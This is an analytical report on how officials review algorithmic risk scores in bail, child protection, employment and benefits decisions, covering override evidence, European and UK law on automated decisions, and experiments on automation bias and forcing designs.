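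Following the tool every time would probably have made decisions worse. No group in the trial did this, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate a range of possible results. Still, the tool alone would have required cash bail from more people who didn't need it, especially among non-white arrestees. Llama 3, an open-source language model, was also harsher than the officials when given the same facts, though this is weak evidence about newer models.

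How much worse the tool is than the officials depends on the relative weight given to unnecessary demands for cash and wrong releases. For new violent crime, the officials' decisions are better even if an unnecessary demand for cash counts only about a third as much as releasing someone who commits a violent offence. For missed court dates, the officials are clearly better only if an unnecessary demand counts at least 1.6 times as much as a wrong release. Below those values the comparison is inconclusive, but it never favours the tool.

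These are interim results from about 40 percent of the trial's cases, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of their method. The results still fit the wider research. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviews the evidence on risk assessment in criminal justice and concludes that these tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### Why the tool won in one city and lost in Wisconsin

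The two bail studies seem to contradict each other because they test different things. Angelova and colleagues adjust the tool's cut-off to match each judge's release rate, so they test only whether it ranks defendants well. Ben-Michael and colleagues test the recommendations as the county had set them, including a cut-off that led to cash bail being recommended for more than a third of people when officials thought a quarter was enough.

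A tool could rank people better than any judge and still lose the second test because its cut-off was too strict. The best remedy would then be to move the cut-off. Letting officials override the tool would also reduce the harshness, but they might spare the wrong people.

De-Arteaga and colleagues measure whether staff followed miscalculated scores less often than correctly calculated ones. Even a corrected score is only a prediction, so a screener who agrees with it may be wrong about the family. Angelova and colleagues point out in a 2022 version of their paper that this approach can't quantify how much overrides raise or lower the accuracy of decisions.

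Whether the tool is working matters too, because equally skilled reviewers can improve a bad tool and spoil a good one. Suppose they reject 60 percent of its wrong results and 20 percent of its right ones:

| Wrong results per 100 | Errors corrected | Right results spoiled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| 40 | 24 | 12 | 28 |

Overrides more than double the good tool's errors, from 10 to 22, and cut the bad tool's from 40 to 28. In general, let d be the share of wrong results that reviewers reject, s the share of right results they reject, and e the tool's error rate. Overrides reduce errors only if d × e is greater than s × (1 − e), which rearranges to:

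e > s / (d + s)

With these numbers, overrides help only if the tool is wrong more than 25 percent of the time. This restates, in terms of the tool's error rate, the earlier rule that more than half of overrides must be right.

The example assumes that all errors are equally easy to notice. In Allegheny, a missing history was visible to anyone who opened the records, so d was probably higher for that kind of error than for most. When a tool is working properly, many of its remaining errors come from events nobody could have foreseen, such as a defendant losing his job two weeks after release, so a reviewer has little chance of catching them.

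The reviewers also differed in what they knew beyond the score. The mid-Atlantic judges usually decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes, and they didn't speak to the defendant first. An Allegheny screener had just heard someone describe what was happening to a child. That kind of information makes it easier to improve on a score, although the weaker judges show that extra facts can make decisions worse when people misread them.

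### Goals the score leaves out

These comparisons require a definition of a mistake, which is harder to settle in sentencing than in bail. The law in the mid-Atlantic city required bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so a judge who released a riskier person out of sympathy was making a mistake by that standard. A sentencing judge may also consider how serious the crime was and how much the offender was to blame.

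Virginia's sentencing score, for example, covers only one of these goals. Stevenson and Doleac found in a 2019 working paper that it led judges to give longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter ones to people with lower scores. The earlier figures, which suggested that judges mostly ignored the score, covered only how often they diverted people from prison or jail. There was no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

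In the published version of *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found no detectable gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration. Judges departed systematically from the recommendations, which suggested that they were pursuing other objectives. According to the abstract of Stevenson's talk for Harvard's data science initiative (HDSI, 2021), judges were explicitly told that the tool was meant to lower the prison population, and the risk scores themselves showed racial disparities.

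These goals can conflict when a defendant is young. Young people reoffend more, so risk tools usually count youth against a defendant, as Pennsylvania's does. But a judge may think that a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old who did the same thing. If she gives the 19-year-old a shorter sentence and he reoffends, a study that measures only reoffending will count her decision as an error, even if she knew the risk and decided that a longer sentence would be unjust.

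Proportionality can also justify an override. Someone who steals food every few weeks is very likely to steal again, so a good risk tool should give him a high score. A long prison sentence would prevent the thefts, but it would be far too severe for what he did. A more accurate tool wouldn't solve this problem, because the prediction is already right.

Child protection also has goals beyond predicted risk. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that screeners have to consider the agency's resources and whether it has recently investigated the family. A screener may trust a high score and still dismiss a report because a colleague visited last week about the same allegation.

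However, officials could use "other goals" to excuse almost any bad decision. Angelova and colleagues checked whether the less accurate judges were giving up some accuracy to treat white and non-white defendants more equally. About a third of all judges produced a smaller racial gap among defendants with the same potential for misconduct than the tool did. But the more accurate judges also tended to be fairer, so concern for racial equality doesn't explain the less accurate judges' results.

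A researcher can test a claim of mercy in a similar way. If a judge says she is lenient because of youth, she should be lenient to young defendants of every race, and her leniency shouldn't vanish for a few shifts after she hears about someone else's violent crime. Systematic departures alone don't prove a good motive, since prejudice produces them too. The law must also allow the reason. A Virginia judge can defend a shorter sentence for a 19-year-old by arguing that he is less to blame, but a bail judge in the mid-Atlantic city couldn't use that argument to release him.

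## When does the law accept a sign-off as a human decision?

In Europe and Britain, people have extra rights when software has effectively decided their case. A judge whose overrides are worse than chance is still making human decisions, but an official who signs off on whatever the software proposes may not be.

### A credit score that counted as a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment (*OQ v Land Hessen*), the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) made it much harder to defend a literal reading of the article, under which a single human signature would take a decision outside its scope.

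SCHUFA is a German company that calculates credit scores and supplies them to lenders. One lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her, it told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret and said that its customers made the actual decisions. Public bodies defend their risk tools in much the same way.

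Article 22 applies only to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect. The court held that "decision" is broad enough to cover a score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. As for the effect, the German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The court concluded that producing a score is already an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it in this way.

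This makes the bank employee's role largely irrelevant. The court didn't need to find out how carefully she had read the file, because it held that the decision was made before she was involved.

A score that counts as a decision can still be lawful. Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, but allows them if they are necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if legislation authorises them and provides safeguards. Williams, in *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making*, points out that public authorities can rarely rely on consent, because people are seldom free to refuse them. Public authorities will therefore usually need legislation. The person also gains rights to human intervention, to contest the result, and to "meaningful information about the logic involved", which SCHUFA had withheld from OQ.

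The GDPR doesn't cover the police or criminal justice authorities when they work on crime. A separate EU directive sets a similar rule for them and is more relevant to Spain's VioGén and Catalonia's RisCanvi.

### Would an agency's default count?

Poland's job centres help test how far the reasoning extends. Poland kept its profiles for about a year after the GDPR began to apply in May 2018, and counsellors were then changing fewer than 4 percent of them, so the share left unchanged looks a lot like "almost all". Allegheny County is outside EU law, but it illustrates a harder case. Staff there investigated 82 percent of the children covered by the high-risk default, and the judgment doesn't settle whether that would be enough. Lawyers are still waiting for the highest courts to clarify when a score plays a "determining role", according to PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score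 in Third-Party Decisions*.

An agency could also argue that its situation is different because it calculates the score and makes the decision itself. The CJEU was worried that if only the bank had made a decision, SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain the score, and the bank couldn't have explained it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. That problem doesn't arise when a job centre runs its own tool, so a court could look only at the counsellor's final decision and ask how much she contributed to it.

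Regulators may be reluctant to accept that argument. On the day of the judgment, Hamburg's data protection authority said in *Effects of the Schufa judgement on AI applications* (2023) that the consequences went far beyond credit scoring and that automated decisions must not play a decisive role. Courts don't have to follow the regulator's interpretation, though.

A low override rate, like Poland's, doesn't show whether reviewers checked the cases. A legal test based only on outcomes would treat careful reviewers the same as those who never opened a file. To tell them apart, the test would have to consider how they reviewed the cases, which someone would have to investigate.

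In *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), Nathan Genicot objects on practical grounds that a credit agency has to tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data, when it may not know how its customers will use the score. The same score can be a decision if a bank relies on it alone, but only a piece of evidence if the bank weighs it with other facts. This should be less of a problem for an agency that sets its own defaults, because it has already written down what follows from each score.

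### The counsellors who satisfied an Austrian court

Austria's courts have applied SCHUFA to a public body's own tool. The Public Employment Service's system, AMAS, estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work from facts such as age, gender, education and health. It sorted them into high, medium and low groups, which affected what help they could get. The data protection authority banned the system in August 2020. Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco (2025), in *Automated Administrative Decisions*, trace the legal argument from SCHUFA to this case.

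The Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof) ruled on AMAS two weeks after the SCHUFA judgment, in *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023). It overturned an earlier decision in the employment service's favour and ordered a new assessment. A later ruling by the court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026) restates the principle that profiling is itself an automated decision if it "decisively guides" what happens next and so significantly affects the person. The court evidently didn't think the principle required a separate credit agency.

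On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court decided that AMAS had met the test, because counsellors' involvement was substantive. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* describes the procedures that persuaded it:

- A counsellor always interviewed the jobseeker before assessing their prospects.
- Training told counsellors to look for things the tool missed, such as motivation, debt and housing problems.
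- Counsellors could see an explanation of the result and ask a colleague in their office to check it.
- They had the authority, and sometimes the duty, to depart from the calculated value, and the software couldn't overwrite their corrections.
- Offices tracked corrections so that managers could intervene if a counsellor routinely accepted the tool's results.

The last procedure, Austria's monitoring, was meant to find counsellors who never disagreed with the algorithm. This is almost the reverse of Poland's approach, which put counsellors under scrutiny when they disagreed. Austrian law also requires the employment service to draw up a support plan for each unemployed person and give reasons for its intended approach, so counsellors had to give some explanation even when they accepted AMAS's result.

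The ruling is weaker evidence of how counsellors would have behaved. The data protection authority cited expert reports that people tend to adopt algorithmic recommendations, and the court answered that there were "no indications" that counsellors would do so despite the guidelines and controls. But the employment service, which had planned to make the tool mandatory in January 2021, never did, so there was no mandatory use to observe. Polish counsellors also had formal authority to correct results, and only records of thousands of cases showed how rarely they used it.

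Nobody is likely to collect such records in Austria. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the employment service had to delete all the AMAS data and that the project is over. The data protection authority could still bring an extraordinary appeal, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025).

The data protection authority had a much easier case that same month, in which an Austrian energy supplier confirmed a customer's online application and then rejected it about a minute later. datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* reports that the authority found no human involvement in the rejection and held that Article 22 applied to the company that had supplied the credit score. Most of the procedures in public agencies fall between that case and AMAS. *When is a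 decision automated?* argues that current legal definitions don't capture the variety of systems that assist human decision-makers without replacing them.

### Britain's test of meaningful human involvement

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but has since replaced it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 introduced four articles into the UK GDPR:

- Article 22A says that a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling.
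- Article 22B restricts such decisions when they use especially sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.
- Article 22C requires safeguards. People must receive information about the decision and be able to comment on it, get a human to intervene and contest the result.
- Article 22D lets ministers make regulations on what does or doesn't count as meaningful human involvement.

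The Data Protection Act's provisions on *Automated individual decision-making* (2018) apply the same test to the police and other law enforcement bodies. They cover only decisions with an adverse effect, and their new version has been fully in force since 5 February 2026.

The new law is clearer than Article 22 about token involvement, but more permissive about automation. The old rules tightly restricted solely automated decisions. Stevens & Bolton's *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2026) explains that organisations now have more freedom to make them if they provide the safeguards. A British agency whose staff rubber-stamp a score may therefore be able to continue, provided it treats the decisions as automated and gives people a way to challenge them. It has less freedom to do this when the score uses health data, as a care assessment almost certainly would.

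The ICO explains the test for automated decision-making (ADM) in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer should have the authority to change the result and a real ability to influence it. She should understand how the system works and where it goes wrong, and take the relevant facts into account. She must do this in every case before the decision takes effect, so if a manager checks only one file in fifty, the other 49 decisions don't count as human.

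Several of the procedures described earlier would have difficulty meeting these criteria, although none of them is subject to British law. Australia's aged care assessors would not meet the requirement for authority. Their main remaining task is entering data for the system, which the ICO says doesn't count as meaningful involvement. A Spanish police officer can raise a risk level that seems too low but can't lower one that seems too high, so her involvement might be meaningful in some cases but not others. Allegheny's supervisors do have authority, but the software doesn't show them the score behind the high-risk label, which makes it harder for them to judge how much weight to give the result.

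The guidance is less clear about checklists and fixed rules. According to the ICO, a system that only applies a simple rule set by a human isn't making a decision of its own. Its example is a shop that decides in advance which payment cards to accept. New Jersey's list of charges that trigger a recommendation against release looks like such a rule. A scored checklist is harder to classify, because people chose every question and its points, but the total still evaluates an individual. The Home Office could argue that IPIC, the subject of Privacy International's complaint, also just applies business rules set by people. If the ICO accepted that argument, some of the most rigid procedures would fall outside the test because humans had written them.

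That part of the guidance could still change, because the version dated 31 March 2026 is a draft. Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance* (2026) gives 29 May 2026 as the closing date for comments. Burges Salmon's *Automated decision-making* (2026) adds that the ICO must also prepare a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which the firm expected later in the year. Organisations have reason to want settled guidance, since the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) found that they were implementing meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

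### Employers who thought they were deciding

The ICO's best evidence on this inconsistency comes from recruitment. It spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, or over 30, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making* (2026). Most described their tools as decision support because a hiring manager reviewed the scores and chose the candidates. The ICO concluded in *Meaningful human involvement* that in practice these employers were using the tools to make solely automated decisions.

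Managers often read the applications of high-scoring candidates and ignored the rest. In the ICO's case study, a tool rates candidates green, amber or red. The manager is trained to review every candidate, but she concentrates on the green ones, looks at some of the amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats these rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked the reject button herself.

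The same procedure can therefore produce human decisions for some people and automated ones for others. Suppose 500 people apply, and the tool rates 100 green, 150 amber and 250 red. A manager who carefully reads all the green applications and 50 of the amber ones may often disagree with the tool. But there has been no meaningful human involvement in the decisions about the other 350 candidates, who have the most reason to want it.

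The ICO described what employers were "likely" doing, and a sample of about 30 can't show how common the problem is. The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 British recruitment professionals in which 37 percent said they automated rejections entirely. The survey came from Zinc, a company that sells background checks, which is a reason for some caution about the figure.

A benefits office or an immigration team could easily make the same mistake. If its software ranks cases and staff work down the list, the people near the bottom may get an outcome that nobody considered. The ICO lets employers fix this either by reading every application properly or by admitting that the tool decides and providing the safeguards.

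### Policies that leave no room for exceptions

Administrative law has a much older rule against officials deciding in advance. When legislation gives an authority discretion, the authority can adopt a policy on how to use that discretion but must remain willing to make exceptions. Lawyers call a breach of this rule fettering discretion.

The leading English case is *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1971). The government could give grants for industrial equipment, but had a policy of refusing them for items that cost less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, upheld the refusal. Lord Reid said that a large authority could have a policy so precise that it amounted to a rule, as long as it didn't "refuse to listen at all" to someone with something new to say.

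Suppose a council has a legal power to help disabled adults, and its manual tells staff to give everyone exactly the hours of care their score indicates. A man whose illness varies from week to week completes the form in a good week and gets too few hours. If the council refuses to consider his explanation because the manual allows no exceptions, it has probably fettered its discretion. Lord Sales, a judge of the UK Supreme Court, notes in *Information Law and Automated Governance* (2023) that an algorithm produces "a completely determined outcome" and in this respect resembles a law more than a policy. This makes it more important to be willing to depart from the algorithm's result.

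A claimant would find it harder to challenge a default that officials can override. If the manual lets staff give extra hours with a supervisor's approval, the council still allows exceptions, even if staff rarely make them. Requiring written reasons and monitoring doesn't amount to refusing to consider exceptions either. The man would need evidence that the council never really considers them, and a low override rate wouldn't prove that. Even if he won, the court would normally tell the council to decide again, and it could give him the same hours after listening to him.

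The rule doesn't apply when legislation itself makes the result binding. It protects discretion that the legislature has given an official, so an official with no discretion can't break it by refusing to depart from the formula. Australia's health department takes the view that its Aged Care Rules make the result binding. An applicant could argue that the department has misread the Rules, or that they go beyond what the Act allows, but either argument would be about the legislation rather than an official's refusal to consider an exception.

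Courts have also had to decide whether a computer can exercise a power that a statute gives to a person. Sales describes *Khan Properties v HMRC*, in which a British tax tribunal considered a £100 penalty that a computer had issued automatically. The law required an officer to impose it, so the tribunal held that the penalty wasn't allowed. Parliament later changed the law to let computers impose such penalties.

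Requiring human thought can work against the citizen. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation*, an Australian taxpayer received an automatically generated letter that seemed to settle what he owed. Most of the judges held that there had been no decision because no official had gone through the "mental process of reaching a conclusion". The tax office could therefore make a less generous decision later.

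Too much discretion can also be unlawful. Sales points to *Bridges*, in which the Court of Appeal found that the rules on facial recognition left police in South Wales too free to choose whom to look for and where to use the cameras. An agency can use this as a legal argument for standardisation, since people need some protection from officials' whims as well as from inflexible rules.

### Loomis and the score that wasn't decisive

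American courts have dealt with the same question in sentencing. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a man challenged his prison sentence because the judge had considered a COMPAS risk score, and the company that made the tool kept its workings secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It held that judges could consider the score as long as it wasn't "determinative", and could give it appropriate weight if they knew the tool's limitations, including disputed evidence that it was less accurate for Black defendants.

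The Wisconsin Supreme Court required written warnings in future reports with COMPAS scores and told judges to explain which other factors independently supported the sentence. This applies even to judges who agree with the score, unlike a rule that requires reasons only for departing from it. But the requirement is easy to satisfy, because a judge can usually point to the crime and the defendant's record. Loomis's judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and nobody could test that. By contrast, the CJEU relied on how banks generally acted on low scores rather than on one lender's account of its reasoning.

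### What the EU AI Act requires of the procedure

The EU's AI Act regulates systems as well as decisions. Article 14 requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include many tools for deciding on public benefits, assessing the risk of reoffending and handling migration cases. The Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't specifically mention child protection, so it might not cover a screening tool like Allegheny's. The Act probably doesn't cover most hand-scored checklists either, because it counts a system as AI only if the system infers how to produce its output, and its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people.

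Most of Article 14 is addressed to the provider, the company or public body that develops the system. The main duties of the deployer, the organisation that uses it, are in Article 26:

| Provision | What it requires | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14(1) | An interface and design that let people oversee the system effectively | Provider |
| Article 14(3) | Oversight measures built into the system, or measures for the deployer to carry out | Provider, then deployer |
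| Article 14(4) | A system supplied so that overseers can understand it, interpret its results, stop it and override it | Provider |
| Article 26(1) | Use of the system according to the provider's instructions | Deployer |
| Article 26(2) | Overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | Deployer |

Article 14(4) comes closest to regulating overrides. The overseer must be able to "disregard, override or reverse" the output in any particular situation, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. A system with no way to do this would be hard to reconcile with that wording. But a provider could comply by including an override button, and nothing in Article 14 expressly prevents the agency from requiring a written explanation and a supervisor's approval each time the button is used.

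The deployer's duties may set some limits. If an agency forbade all overrides, as Australia has done for home care funding, it would be difficult to argue that its overseers had the "authority" Article 26 requires. A heavy caseload might also deprive them of the necessary support. A provider's instructions could go further and require reviewers to record their own opinion first, or to give reasons whether they accept or reject a result. The deployer would then have to follow those instructions. But the Act doesn't oblige providers to include such requirements, and Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and resources.

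Article 14 also names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it, but this awareness doesn't reduce the work involved in an override.

When software identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face, Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act generally forbids the deployer to act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Inaction is therefore the default, and agreeing with the software takes more work than disagreeing. The EU's legislators wrote no similar rule for risk scores, which makes it harder to argue that Article 14 implicitly limits the paperwork required to override one.

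Courts are unlikely to settle these questions soon. The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, including benefits, policing and migration, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Tools that public authorities already use may have longer, because the original Act gave them until August 2030 to comply.

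## Which procedures help reviewers catch errors?

The EU's AI Act requires that people can "effectively" oversee high-risk systems, but an agency could fulfil many of its duties under the Act without knowing whether its reviewers catch any mistakes. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, try to pin down what the word requires. They treat oversight as a way of reducing risk, and argue that a person can do this only if she meets four conditions at once. Many of the procedures in earlier sections damage at least one of them:

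| Condition | What the reviewer needs | Procedures that damage it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | An action that really changes the outcome | Australia's ban on overrides in home care funding |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the case, the tool and her options | Allegheny's hidden scores, Poland's five-minute interviews |
| Self-control | The attention to make a decision and carry it through | Exhausting caseloads, long runs of routine confirmations |
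| Fitting intentions | The wish to do the job properly | Reasons required only for disagreement, scrutiny only of overrides |

Sterz and colleagues distinguish an option that makes no difference, such as a broken stop button, from one that works but is unattractive. Paperwork belongs in the last row because it can make an override unattractive without stopping it from working. A Polish counsellor who typed a justification changed the profile, so she had causal power. But Sterz and colleagues point out that people who must file a report after each override may leave a result alone if they think they have no good explanation for changing it.

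The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort.

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Ben Green doubts that better procedures would be enough. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* surveys 41 policies from around the world. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion and seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that all three approaches depend on people being able to tell an algorithm's good results from its bad ones, which they mostly cannot do.

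Research has found limits to several of the usual safeguards. Police in London judged facial recognition matches to be correct at three times the true rate, although they were not required to follow the system. Explanations of an algorithm's output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. In simulated bail and sentencing decisions, people who saw a risk score gave risk more weight relative to other factors. A judge who treats the score as one factor among many may therefore be weighing the others differently.

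Green also objects that oversight policies make flawed tools look safe. If officials distrust a tool so much that they want staff to override it often, he thinks they should improve it or stop using it. He proposes that an agency justify in writing why the decision should involve an algorithm at all, and show by experiment that its staff can oversee it. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan before the agency could use the tool. He bases this proposal on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval for surveillance technology.

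Research on automation bias provides a good reply to the claim about ability. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online workers, who were paid to finish quickly and had no stake in the task. All four studies that didn't find the bias gave experts a task that fitted their work. In studies that found the bias under similar conditions, it was much weaker.

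Some of the field evidence also favours reviewers. Green acknowledges that Allegheny's screeners noticed many scores that were too low. In the child protection trial in *Better Together?*, teams who could see the algorithm's score produced smaller racial, gender and economic disparities in investigations than the researchers estimate the algorithm alone would have produced.

But the mid-Atlantic bail judges were also professionals making real decisions, and most of them made poor decisions when they overrode their tool, so expertise and a realistic task evidently aren't enough. These mixed results weaken the case for Green's general pessimism but strengthen the case for his proposal to require each agency to test its own reviewers. Part of his argument doesn't depend on how well reviewers catch errors. Even if officers caught every false match, their police force would still have to answer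 people who object to it scanning faces at all.

### How a powerless reviewer takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how a human operator can take the blame when an automated system fails. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

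Green describes a case in Detroit where police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the system blamed its users. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work and said that facial recognition hadn't failed, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer, who could have investigated more thoroughly but hadn't chosen the system.

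An official who can't change the result has a much stronger defence against blame. Sterz and colleagues argue that someone without causal power, knowledge or self-control isn't morally responsible for the outcome. The official may still be blamed, however, if she is the only person who signed the letter.

Taking away a reviewer's choice may also make her less careful. In the experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), people oversaw a system in a scenario that ended in a drone crash. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. They were probably right that the link was weaker, but a reviewer who feels that way has little reason to look for errors.

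### Judging the case before seeing the score

The most researched remedy is to make reviewers commit to a view before they see the score. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function because it interrupts quick acceptance of an answer. *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an early test by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, compared three forcing designs with two kinds of explanation and with no AI. The 199 online participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a dish. Forcing reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) notes that people preferred and trusted the designs that didn't force them to think first.

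In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) ran a test much closer to public administration. They modelled it on RisCanvi, the Catalan prison tool, with which officials disagreed only 3.2 percent of the time according to research they cite. In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness testimony about three criminal cases and rated each defendant's probability of guilt as low, medium or high. A fictitious AI's ratings, also shown to them, matched the testimony in two cases and contradicted it in the last.

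Half the participants gave their own judgement first and then confirmed or changed the AI's rating. The others did the same two steps in reverse. The table shows how many were right in the case where the AI was wrong:

| | Judged first | Saw the AI's rating first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement | 66% | 37% |
| Decision to confirm or change the AI's rating | 43% | 34% |

The top row shows how much a wrong rating can distort someone's judgement. But an agency would act on the decision in the bottom row, where the difference was small enough to be due to chance. People who had judged the case well on their own often gave up the right answer once they saw the wrong rating.

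Of the 74 people who judged first, only 10 ended up endorsing the AI's mistaken rating. By subtraction, another 32 chose "medium". In a real agency, that compromise might still put a low-risk person above a cut-off.

Seeing the AI's rating also helps when the rating is right. In the two cases where it matched the testimony, 63 percent of people who had already seen the rating judged both cases correctly, compared with 35 percent of those who hadn't. An agency that kept only the first, unaided judgements would lose that benefit.

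In a second experiment, Agudo and colleagues asked 260 people to rate the probability of guilt from 0 to 100 in nine cases with less ambiguous testimony. When the testimony pointed to innocence but the AI suggested guilt, people who hadn't yet seen the AI's rating gave an average of 18, while those who had seen it gave an average of 28. The wrong rating again influenced people, though both averages were still well on the side of innocence.

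In a radiography experiment, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* found a similar weakness among people with relevant training, who interpreted each image before receiving AI feedback. Wrong feedback still lowered their accuracy by 4.8 percentage points, and by 9.6 points among students. Correct feedback raised it by 13.4 points overall, so people should still be able to revise their first answer.

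The most worrying result for public agencies comes from a 373-participant experiment on psychiatric violence-risk decisions, cited in *AI Watchdog* (2026). Three forcing interventions failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. Judging violence risk is much closer to bail or child protection work than finding carbohydrates in a dish is.

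All this evidence comes from experiments rather than live public decisions. Writing down a first opinion takes time, and *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often find the most effective interventions frustrating. An agency could limit the extra work by asking for a first opinion only when the score is near a cut-off. The reviewer would then know that the score was close to the cut-off, but not which side it was on.

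### Giving reasons for agreement too

Sterz and colleagues' worry about override reports suggests a simple change, which is to ask for reasons whether the reviewer accepts or rejects the recommendation. In the override-threshold model, the burden c then falls on both choices. Following the recommendation costs the reviewer qL + c and overriding it costs (1 − q)M + c, so c cancels out and she overrides if:

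q > M / (L + M)

Equal paperwork lowers the threshold from 0.6 to 0.5 when L and M are both 10 and c is 2. If following the tool protects the reviewer from blame, so that L is only 5, the threshold falls from 0.8 to about 0.67. Equal paperwork removes the penalty for extra effort in both cases, but in the second the reviewer still has more to lose from her own mistake than from the tool's.

The experiment with 2,784 people makes this plausible because it shows that effort matters, but it didn't test written reasons for agreement. Comparing teams with different rules on explanations, as suggested earlier for IPIC, would be a much better test.

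In an office that accepts 970 of 1,000 recommendations, requiring a five-minute explanation for each acceptance would add about 81 hours of work. Requiring explanations for a random tenth of acceptances would cut this to about eight hours, but it would also restore most of the imbalance between accepting and overriding a recommendation, because reviewers who accepted one would usually not have to write anything.

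Reviewers would also soon learn to write a stock sentence, such as "score consistent with file". It might be more useful to ask them for the strongest fact against the outcome they chose, because that is harder to answer without opening the file and a supervisor can check the answer. It would be equally fair to stop requiring written reasons for disagreeing with the score, but the agency would then lose the explanations that help it find faulty rules.

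### Accountability for the review

Telling people that they are responsible doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, randomly assigned physicians to different statements about who was responsible for a diagnosis. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases, saw advice from GPT-5.2 and could then revise the answer. The results cover 96 physicians, 24 in each group:

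| What the physicians were told | Correct final diagnoses |
|---|---|
| No statement about responsibility | 59.2% |
| The physician is fully responsible | 59.6% |
| The physician and the AI's developers share responsibility equally | 49.6% |
| Reminders of responsibility appear when physician and AI disagree | 71.7% |

Full responsibility made almost no difference. The apparent harm from shared responsibility could be chance, but the gain from reminders was statistically significant. Physicians in the shared-responsibility and reminder groups revised their diagnoses more often than the others, so more revision alone doesn't indicate better or worse oversight. Unlike a one-sided justification, the reminders appeared whether the physician went on to keep the original diagnosis or adopt the AI's. Liu and Wu warn that such prompts might lose their effect if people saw them all the time, as doctors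 do with drug alerts.

Their experiment tested only the effect of who was responsible. A 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick came closer to testing the effect of what people are responsible for. Students in a simulated flight task showed less automation bias when the researchers held them accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. Neither experiment compared accountability for the outcome with accountability for the process. Under process accountability, a manager asks which records the reviewer opened and how she weighed them, and doesn't judge her by what happened later.

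Process accountability is attractive in bail and child protection, where a careful decision can turn out badly, but it could also backfire. Suppose a manager stops blaming people for bad outcomes, so that L and M both fall from 10 to 3, but each override still carries a paperwork burden of 2. The threshold rises from 0.6 to 0.83 because the paperwork is now larger relative to L and M. To avoid this, the manager would have to cut the paperwork or treat a careless acceptance as seriously as a careless override.

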